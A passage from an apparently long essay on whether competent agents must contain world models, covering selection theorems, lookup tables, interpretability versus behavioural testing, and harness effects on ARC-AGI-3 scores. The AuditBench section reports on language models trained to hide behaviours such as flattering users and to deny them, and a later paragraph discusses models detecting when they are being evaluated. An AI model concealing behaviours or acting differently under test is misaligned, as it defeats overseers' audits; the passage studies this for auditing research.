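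Each attempt adds two subgoals (making the attempt and getting the required result), and pressing the button adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

For P = 0.5, the permitted error is about 0.10 when n is 51 and d is 0.02, and about 0.07 when n is 201 and d is 0.5. An agent that does only half as well as possible on very long tasks must therefore determine a more accurate model than one that is almost perfect on shorter tasks. The model can still omit rare events. If P is 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.01 even with n = 201 and d = 0.02, so the agent need not distinguish a one per cent hazard from no hazard.

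Agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup from the left or the right and cares only about holding it at the next step. It should choose the left whether the left and right success rates are 90 and 60 per cent or 9 and 6 per cent. It needs to know only which action is better, not how good either one is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals places no limits on any individual transition probability. They argue that their main theorem, which applies to agents with longer-term goals, counts against Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not require representations of the world.

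One objection is that the goals in the proof are really prediction questions, so it is unsurprising that an agent that handles them well contains predictions. A waiter who drops one glass in five hundred is very good at carrying glasses, but he may have no idea whether he would drop more than three in a thousand. He could easily fail the theorem's condition, and the theorem would then not apply to him. The objection is fair for particular skills but weaker for general competence, because ordinary tasks include choices between uncertain plans. The maintenance robot has to judge whether it is more likely to complete the repair or to find the engineer, and a robot that often misjudged such odds would not be very capable.

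### Random choices, simpler goals and single tasks

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption but has to require a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the buttons shows why. One of the two options always comes true, so the robot succeeds half the time if it makes all the attempts. No robot can do better than always succeeding, so this one does at least half as well as the best possible robot without knowing anything about P.

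Below one half, the theorem still holds, with a larger permitted error. The figures here are for P = 0.5:

| Depth n | Failure rate d | Largest error if the agent never randomises | Largest error if it may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 201 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 201 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 201 | 0.5 | 0.07 | No limit proved |

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Each goal can offer a choice between just two particular sequences, such as a run of successes and a single failure, whereas a goal such as "at most six successes in ten attempts" covers hundreds. Suppose the best possible robot would rather bet on seven successful grasps in a row than on one failure, but would rather bet on one failure than on eight successful grasps in a row. If P is the probability that a grasp succeeds, then P⁷ is at least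 1 − P and P⁸ is at most 1 − P, so these two choices put P between about 0.797 and 0.812.

These goals are still unusual. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a more ordinary agent that maximises one reward, and calculates how much its policy reveals about the world. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign an action to each state. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions wherever they differ turns a world where one is best into a world where the other is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds, so learning which one is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. This is n log₂ m bits of information, exactly the number needed to write the policy down.

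With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information about the world. The world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so this is far too few bits for a full model. The calculation assumes that all possible worlds were equally likely beforehand and that the policy is exactly optimal. Even so, it suggests that the amount an agent must contain about its world depends heavily on how many different things the agent can do. A specialist that does one job perfectly may need very little information about the rest of its world.

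### Average performance and incomplete observation

Real agents usually fail completely at some tasks, which Richens and colleagues' condition allows only if d is 1. In their experiment, which used a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth tested. Their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

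Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem that fits this finding better, because it limits only the agent's average regret and allows the agent to randomise. He treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent backs the wrong side with probability w. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success, is

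w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better side wins 80 per cent of the time, an agent with an average regret of 0.03 backs the wrong side only 4 per cent of the time. If the better side wins 55 per cent of the time, an agent with the same regret backs the wrong side about 17 per cent of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but we can infer little about how it handles close ones.

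Incomplete observation is a harder problem. Cifuentes's version of the theorem applies even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random until it has made all its attempts at the cup, without ever knowing that it has done so. It only needs to judge which button to press. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent in that world wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

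Nayebi avoids this oddity by making the bets concern future observations. He also proves that such agents need memory. Suppose an agent saw someone put a key in either the left drawer or the right one, and both drawers are now closed. The agent must bet on whether opening the left drawer would reveal the key. The chance is 90 per cent if the agent saw the key go into the left drawer and 10 per cent if it saw the key go into the right one. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish these two histories, it must bet the same way after both. Always betting that the key would be found gives a regret of 0 after the first history and 0.89 after the second, while tossing a coin gives 0.44 after each. The average is 0.44 either way, so an agent with a lower average regret must remember which drawer it was.

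Even perfect betting may not reveal an agent's probabilities. An agent that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the key is in the left drawer bets the same way as one that is 90 per cent sure. To tell them apart, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lotteries' chances run from 5 to 95 per cent in steps of 10, an agent that prefers the bet to every lottery up to 65 per cent, and prefers every lottery from 75 per cent up to the bet, puts the event's probability between 65 and 75 per cent.

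### Different tasks require different structure

Results of this kind are known as selection theorems, a term Nayebi takes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Nayebi mainly concludes that competence requires only the structure that an agent's tasks test. If the tasks require memory of past events, the agent must have that memory. If the same question has opposite answers in different circumstances, such as a wet season and a dry one, the agent must keep track of which circumstances it is in. Nayebi compares the variables that track circumstances to moods, since they could influence behaviour across many tasks, but the theorem shows only that the agent must distinguish the circumstances.

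He also argues that tasks falling into separate blocks select for "informational modularity". The proof shows that the agent's memory must preserve the relevant distinctions within each block, but not that it must store them in separate parts. A person who is good at both chess and cooking must remember facts relevant to each, even if every brain cell were involved in both. The theorem therefore gives little support to structural criteria that require separate modules.

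Some knowledge isn't needed for any goal in a given world. Suppose a lamp lights half the time whichever of two buttons a person presses. In one version, a hidden coin decides in advance whether the lamp will light, regardless of the button. In another, the coin decides which button will work. If someone presses one button and the lamp lights, the other button would also have lit it in the first version but not in the second. An agent could be perfect at every goal in either version without knowing which one it was in, because each button has the same chance of lighting the lamp in both.

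Tasks that involve changes to the world may require more internal structure. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Suppose an alarm and a sprinkler in a building always go off together. A cleaning robot can plan around them without knowing whether the alarm triggers the sprinkler or the sprinkler triggers the alarm. But if somebody disconnects the alarm, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the sprinkler will still go off. So what must be inside a competent agent depends on the tasks.

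### What the theorems leave open

A policy specifies an action for every history and goal, but not how a system computes that action. A giant lookup table with an entry for every history and goal could therefore meet the theorems' conditions, and Richens and colleagues' procedure would extract an accurate model from it.

The model is easy to find in such a table. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the red-or-blue questions for 25 attempts at each transition take up about 50,000 entries. For a transition with a probability of 0.7, the entries are blue for every k up to 17 and red from 18 onwards, so the point where the colour changes indicates the probability. But the table's other entries are not computed from these, so changing these to indicate a probability of 0.2 would leave the rest of the table the same.

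Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. But their statement that a capable agent "must have learned" a model goes beyond the proof, because a table that arose by accident would determine the same model without any learning.

The theorems therefore can't be used to refute Block's argument that a system might behave intelligently without being intelligent. The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, so any two systems with the same policy contain the same model in this sense, however different they are inside. A functional definition and a criterion that requires this kind of model will give the same result for capable general agents, but only because the criterion depends on behaviour too.

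Nayebi's results on memory come closer to internal structure, but a system that remembers its whole history satisfies them automatically, because it never confuses two histories. He also proves that any two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks must have equivalent memories, meaning that each can be translated into the other. This is the nearest thing in these papers to a proof that competence determines structure. But it assumes that neither agent's memory makes distinctions the tasks don't require. That is an assumption about internal structure, and a table with a separate entry for every history doesn't meet it.

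### The agent structure problem

The agent structure problem is the question of whether competence requires a more specific organisation. Scott Garrabrant posed it by asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One possible definition he suggested is that an agent-like architecture has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He thought the question was badly specified and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the answer both yes and interesting.

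Garrabrant didn't regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because an agent-like search may be the only way to produce such a table. He therefore widened the claim to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, since something still has to pick out the table that works.

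As with the parity table, this is plausible as a claim about evidence of a table's origin. But the wider claim does not show that the two kinds of definition pick out the same systems, because the table behaves like an agent while the agent-like architecture may belong entirely to its makers.

The wider claim could also become close to trivial if anything that carries information about the world counts as a model and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search. Reliably hitting an unlikely target always takes some information about how to hit it. For example, a *Sphex* wasp responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time, so it is hard to see any search inside it. Under these broad definitions, someone could still say that evolution did the searching and that the wasp's ancestral surroundings served as the model.

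Wentworth favours a more demanding version, based on Thomas Kwa's statement of the problem. The conjecture is that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a largely self-contained subsystem that interacts with the rest of the system, including the world model, only through a narrow interface. It doesn't have to try every possible action. The conjecture is about how the system is organised, so no amount of information in a policy would be enough to establish it.

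Alex Altair, Harwood and Faustino study whether good performance requires a world model, which they treat as one part of the larger question of whether competence requires a particular internal structure. They measure how much information the policy provides and deliberately leave its architecture aside.

The word "robustly" excludes some apparent counterexamples to Wentworth's version. A malicious program can take over computers around the world with no model or search of its own, but only until someone fixes the flaw it exploits. Natural selection is harder to exclude, because it has produced organisms that thrive in an enormous range of conditions, yet it has no obvious part that predicts outcomes and no part that compares plans.

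Suppose a computer sends out a hundred simple robots each day to collect ore, and each night it makes slightly altered copies of the ones that collected the most. Over time the robots improve, although nothing in the computer represents the mine. An engineer then trains a program to predict how much ore each design would collect, and the computer searches for designs with high predicted yields. The computer now has an explicit model and an explicit search, but it steers towards the same result as before, only in fewer days.

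A system can also perform well without keeping its model of the world separate from its planning. One agent might first work out the most likely state of the world and then choose the best plan for it. Another could start with a rough plan, generate a few possible models that fit its observations, adjust the plan slightly to suit them, discard the models and repeat. With enough repetitions, the second agent could reach much the same plan, though it would probably need more computation, and its memory would never contain a settled model of the world. If anything favours the first design, it is likely to be a limit on time, computation or size.

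### Limited memory in growing environments

A limit on an agent's size can force it to have internal structure that good performance alone does not require. Suppose an agent hears either a click or nothing at each tick of a clock. Each click toggles a hidden lamp, which is off at the start. When a bell rings, the agent may toggle the lamp once, and it succeeds if the lamp ends up on. This is equivalent to finding the parity of a string of bits, because the agent should toggle the lamp only if the number of clicks was even.

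If the bell always rings within 20 ticks, the agent could have a different memory state for each of the 2,097,151 possible histories, with the right action stored for each. It would succeed every time and never return to an earlier state. If the bell may ring after any number of ticks, an agent with a finite number of states can't have a different one for each history. It has to reuse states, and it can succeed only if it reuses them in certain ways.

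1. Two histories that leave the lamp in different conditions can never lead to the same state, because the agent would act in the same way after both and fail after one of them.
2. The states the agent can reach therefore fall into two groups, one for when the lamp is on and one for when it is off.
3. A click always moves the agent from one group to the other, and silence always leaves it in the same group.

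If we ignore the differences within each group, we are left with the two-state parity machine. The agent has to forget almost everything about a long history, but it must always remember whether the lamp is on. The state that tracks the lamp also determines what the agent does, so this information has a causal role, unlike the probabilities hidden in the giant table.

A standard result in the theory of such machines is that an agent with at most ten states will succeed in runs of every length if it succeeds in all 2,047 possible runs of up to ten ticks. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite number of successful runs would guarantee this.

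The lamp is a very easy case, since the agent needs only one bit and has to be right every time. The argument also doesn't show that a small agent that succeeds in ever larger environments must have a map or make plans. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall will find its way out of any maze, however large, whose walls are all connected to the outer boundary. It needs only a few states, too few to store a map of a large maze. But if its task were to take the shortest way out, following the wall would often fail.

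## What internal evidence adds to test results

Two systems with the same test score, such as the wall-following robot and one with a map, may still behave differently in untested situations, and testers can't try every situation. If a system answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate on questions chosen in the same way is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The result gives no such guarantee for other kinds of question, but looking inside the system might.

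### A hundred networks with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave an early demonstration of how much a good test can miss. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and proceeded as follows:

1. They made 100 copies of BERT and added a small classifier to each, with random starting weights.
2. They trained every copy on the same pairs of sentences, in a different order each time, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
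3. They tested the copies on new pairs from the same collection.
4. They tested them again on pairs meant to catch networks that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words.

"The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that uses this shortcut will say that it does.

| Test | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
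|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Same words, and the first sentence does imply the second | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Same words, but it doesn't | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passive sentences (also part of that row) | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The second row rules out one explanation, that some networks were just less likely to answer "yes" in general. The table also shows that none of the networks had mastered the grammar, though some failed worse than others. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the special pairs. Even the best network did only modestly better than that on swapped sentences, and all of them failed on passives.

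McCoy and colleagues found these differences with another test, without looking inside the networks. Juneja and colleagues later found a corresponding difference in the networks' weights, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). If each possible setting of a network's weights is a place on a map, and the height of the ground there is the network's error, the copies that did relatively well on the special pairs lay in one valley and the copies that relied on shortcuts lay in another.

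Later models also vary from run to run. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on image models trained to judge whether two shapes are the same, with only the order of the training examples differing between runs. In the two best set-ups, one or two runs out of five did much worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images. Larger models are not necessarily more consistent. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared 1,000 training runs each of BERT's standard and large versions on a single task, and estimated the standard deviation in true accuracy at 0.21 percentage points for the standard version and 2.08 for the large one. Those estimates are for ordinary test questions, not unfamiliar ones. All these models are tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about how much today's leading language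 models would vary.

### Good predictions without the law of gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law of gravitation explained that shape and also applied to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law or only learn to predict orbits, as Kepler did.

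1. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.
2. They made up 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples. The right answers depended in a simple way on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which are the quantities that determine their motion in Newton's theory.
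3. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task and recorded its answers for other orbits.
4. They compared these answers with those of a program that received the Newtonian quantities directly.

If the network relied on those quantities, it should treat two situations alike whenever the quantities are alike, no matter which task it has just learned. But it often gave different answers for very similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

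Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the sun's pull, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a program that had the true quantities.

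One objection is that the network had too little information to work out the force. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a heavy planet and a light one on the same path around a much heavier sun move almost identically, so a record of positions reveals little about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection with a further experiment that used pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave the network two correct answers from each orbit. The network still did badly, and the best-fitting formula was still wrong.

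A more lasting limitation is that the researcher has to choose which world model to test for. A network that relied on the size, shape and period of each ellipse could predict orbits very well and still fail this test. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear, and argues that a network's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from limited data) guide which world model it acquires. In an earlier study that Vafa and colleagues cite, a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation. The failure therefore seems to come from how the network was built and trained, and it doesn't show that learning to predict can never lead to the underlying law. It is also consistent with the theorems about world models, which require an agent to contain only what its tasks demand.

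Vafa and colleagues used a behavioural method, although people often cite their study as evidence about what is inside a network. They chose not to read the network's internal states, partly because a state can contain information that the network never uses. They tested how the network learns rather than what it already does. In the board game Othello, networks that did better on this kind of test also tended to do better when trained on new questions about the board.

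### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal structure of networks. Its example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. A small network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving the pixel's colour as output, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every position on the grid. Each internal unit's activity can be drawn in the same way.

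1. Kumar and colleagues took the network behind a picture of a skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computed.
2. They kept this layout, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce error, until it drew the same skull.
3. They drew the activity of every unit in both networks.
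4. They changed one weight at a time and watched what happened to the skull.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing certain weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry didn't appear until the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the skull meaninglessly.

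Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because information that could be stored once, such as the shape of an eye socket, is split among disconnected parts of the network, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The researchers suspect that large AI models have the same flaw, and that it makes the models worse at generalising, creating and learning.

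The contrast between the networks is striking, but there are reasons for caution. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate, although they also released the complete set. The trained network might be orderly in a way that only shows up in combinations of units, but when they changed many weights together in random directions, the result was much the same. It is harder to know how far the finding extends, because the bred skull descended from pictures that were already symmetrical, while the other network was trained on a single skull, with nothing to indicate that its mouth could open. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on a great many skulls might produce a more orderly network.

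Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is much thinner. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 got both right. They say GPT-4 may have acquired one general procedure, or may just have had enough practice to hide the lack of one. This is a fair point, but it means that correcting any particular error would not refute their hypothesis.

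### Predicting failures from the inside

If internal disorder matters for behaviour, internal measurements should help predict failures that ordinary tests miss. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* on 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets. A network could classify the training strings correctly by checking that every closing bracket matched an earlier opening one, or just by checking that there were equal numbers of each. The string "())(" has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested. No such string appeared in training, and all the networks scored at least 99 per cent on ordinary strings.

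Li and colleagues then used only ordinary strings to examine which brackets each network gave weight to when it answered. Networks with a component that singled out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when the researchers disabled these components, they found that some had worked against the rule. An internal feature can therefore be a good sign of what a system will do without causing it.

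Internal evidence clearly succeeded here, but that doesn't show that looking inside a network is better than testing it. Anyone who suspects that a network is only counting can check by giving it "())(". The internal pattern is useful to someone who can't run that test, but Li and colleagues had to know both rules before they could recognise it.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied image networks that people use in practice. A network's internal responses to many pictures of dogs form a cloud of points, and they measured, roughly, how many dimensions such clouds occupy and how efficiently the network has compressed them. In experiments with smaller networks, overly compressed clouds went with poor results on new kinds of image. They then took 20 published networks, each available in an older version and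 a newer one that scored higher on the original test, and asked which version would be more useful for nine other collections of images, including flowers, cars and aircraft.

The published results show a clear prediction for 14 networks, or 126 comparisons. The first four rows below, calculated from those results, show how other ways of choosing a version would have done.

| Way of choosing the version | Correct choices |
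|---|---|
| Higher score on the original test | 32% |
| Always the older version | 67% |
| Better result on one of the other eight collections, picked at random | 64% |
| Better result on most of three other collections | 72% |
| Internal measurements | 73% |

(Chou and colleagues give 37 per cent for the original test, apparently counting all 20 networks.)

The internal measurements did far better than the original test and about as well as three extra tests, and they needed no new images. But always choosing the older version would have done nearly as well, because the older version was better in most cases. The 126 comparisons may therefore amount to a few observations repeated many times. The measurements were right in only one of nine cases for the largest network in the group. In separate experiments on blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images, the ordinary test score was the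 best predictor. The evidence is promising, but it does not yet justify trusting the measurements on a new kind of network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods of looking inside models.

### Internal tools against more varied tests

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared internal tools directly with wider testing. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

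| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The internal tools also included some that break a model's activity into recognisable features or describe it in words. None did as well as the three tools with varied prompts. On one of the easier groups of models, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they didn't help on harder groups.

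In the most direct comparison available, running more varied tests worked best. That result partly reflects the ability of the agent doing the investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, couldn't separate it from noise or failed to turn it into a guess. A better agent might narrow the gap. The comparison was also limited to hidden behaviours that the researchers could bring out and confirm, and varied prompts would be less effective at finding a behaviour with a very rare trigger.

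*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a possible way to expose hidden behaviours without finding what triggers them. The auditor trains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples, and the hidden behaviours then appear. The method changes the model's internals but still relies on observing its behaviour. It has worked in controlled settings, but according to the paper it still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

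Varied tests have another weakness if a model can tell when someone is testing it, because it might behave differently in all of them than it does in ordinary use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability in 11 models, both by asking them and by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on their internal activity. For one model with a billion parameters, the probe had an 87 per cent chance of ranking a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, while the model's own answers were right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A tester who only asked this model would conclude that it couldn't tell the difference. But the probe shows that the information is there, not that the model uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues didn't rely on probes.

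### Structure as evidence and structure as definition

Suppose that internal measurements eventually become much better at predicting failures. There would still be two ways to understand their importance.

On the *evidence view*, what a system can do defines its capability, and its internal structure is evidence of what it would do in untested situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the bracket networks follow the nesting rule, and that the telltale pattern occurs in 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Finding the pattern raises the probability that a network follows the rule from 50 to 89 per cent. If the network then correctly rejects "())(" and fifty other strings like it, the pattern adds almost no information about how it will treat such strings. Internal evidence is therefore most valuable when tests are expensive, dangerous or impossible, and becomes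 less valuable as test results accumulate.

On the *definition view*, the internal difference is itself a difference in intelligence, even if no possible test would reveal it. Block took this position about his lookup table, and someone could say the same of the devices that compute parity by different means. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) comes close to this view. It holds that a model generalises only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced its data, so even a highly accurate model can fail to generalise. But the difference is supposed to show up in unfamiliar cases, so this is a claim about behaviour, and experiments could contradict it by finding one network that handles new cases reliably through a quite different process.

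Kumar and colleagues' skull example can support either view. They call the trained network an "imposter" even though its picture of the skull is perfect, which sounds like defining intelligence by internal structure. But they say its internal disorder matters because it would make the network worse at learning and at producing new pictures. A functional definition such as Chollet's, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, would already count these effects.

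Whether any test could reveal the difference depends on what counts as a test:

| What the tester may do | Would it distinguish the two skull networks? |
|---|---|
| Ask for the colour of any pixel in the picture | No |
| Ask for colours beyond the edge of the picture | Quite possibly, since nobody trained them to match there |
| Train both to draw a different picture | Kumar and colleagues expect so, but changing weights one at a time doesn't measure it |
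| Change a weight and look at the result | Yes |

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two networks can look the same to an observer and still respond differently to interventions. The more interventions a tester can make, the fewer internal differences stay hidden. If the tester can alter any unit and record the consequences, the tests will reveal the network's whole causal organisation, and the two views will rarely disagree about which systems differ.

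The evidence view gains support whenever an internal measurement predicts a failure that nobody had tested for, as with the brackets. If such measurements kept making wrong predictions about new systems, people would have less practical reason to look inside them, although effects could still define capability.

The definition view can gain support only indirectly. If orderly networks turned out to learn faster, generalise better and recover from damage more easily, scientists might decide to define intelligence by that order, as doctors came to define tuberculosis by its bacterium. If most people who understood exactly how a system worked still refused to call it intelligent, that would also be evidence about what the word means.

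No observation could refute the definition view, because on that view the two systems differ in intelligence in a way that is assumed to have no observable effect under the permitted tests. This doesn't make the view false or meaningless. Experiments can't refute the claim that effects define capability either, because both are proposals about how to use a word.

Supporters of the definition view have their own difficulty, because they must say which internal differences matter. An engineer could swap two units in the same layer of the skull network, along with all their connections, and the network would draw the same picture. It would be different inside, but nobody would call it more or less intelligent. Supporters therefore need a reason to count the orderliness of the units and ignore their positions. The most natural reason appeals to an effect, since orderliness affects what the network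 can go on to learn.

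## Which system has the capability?

Before testing a system or looking inside it, someone has to decide what counts as part of it. This is easy for a network that draws a skull, but harder for anything that relies on its surroundings to get things done, which includes most people and nearly every AI system in use.

### An ant and a notebook

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It goes round pebbles and over ridges of sand, so a drawing of its path would look complicated. But the ant may be following very simple rules, such as heading for the nest and turning aside at each obstacle. Simon concludes that the path's complexity comes mainly from the beach. The same ant would walk almost straight across a sheet of glass.

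Simon thought that people, too, are fairly simple systems in complicated surroundings. To make this plausible, he proposed treating the contents of a person's long-term memory as part of the environment instead of part of the person.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers moved the boundary in the other direction in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument runs as follows:

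1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory.
2. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. It is always at hand, he consults it automatically, and he trusts it.
3. If a process would count as thinking when it happened inside the head, it should also count when it happens outside.
4. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, which is part of his mind.

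Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a causal connection does not make something part of a system. The metal strip in a thermostat bends when the room warms up, but the bending happens in the strip, not the room. They are right that connection isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers also rely on what the notebook does. Unlike the room, which doesn't bend, the notebook stores an address itself.

Adams and Aizawa therefore need a further reason to exclude the notebook, and they offer two. Written words have meaning only by convention, which they think is not true of thoughts. Human memory also has features that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Requiring such features is a structural criterion that is too narrow as a test of capability, because someone who remembered the middle of the list just as well would not have a worse memory.

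We can apply a functional definition of intelligence without deciding what Otto believes. It can be true both that Otto can reliably find the museum and that he cannot, if the first statement is about Otto with his notebook and the second is about Otto without it.

### Two harnesses for one model

A recent AI result raises the same question. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and a system scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

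The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model must select what to preserve in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to make room.

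Suppose a player discovers on turn 12 that a blue switch opens a door, and suspects that a yellow one closes it. If the player writes down only the discovery, the suspicion is lost by turn 13 with the Standard harness but may still be available with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
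| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected the score much more than the amount of reasoning did. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the right-hand column probably mean little. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

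OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already proposed an explanation for a similar gap, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible and fits ARC Prize's later results.

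With the Standard harness, Astra is in roughly Otto's position. Its notes were compact. One recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing, and whether the player was carrying anything. But at maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points lower with its notes than with its reasoning preserved. So we can test whether a notebook does the same job as a memory, and in this case it didn't. Neither the notes nor the preserved reasoning is part of the model's weights, so the difference isn't that one store was inside the model and the other outside.

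### Three descriptions of the result

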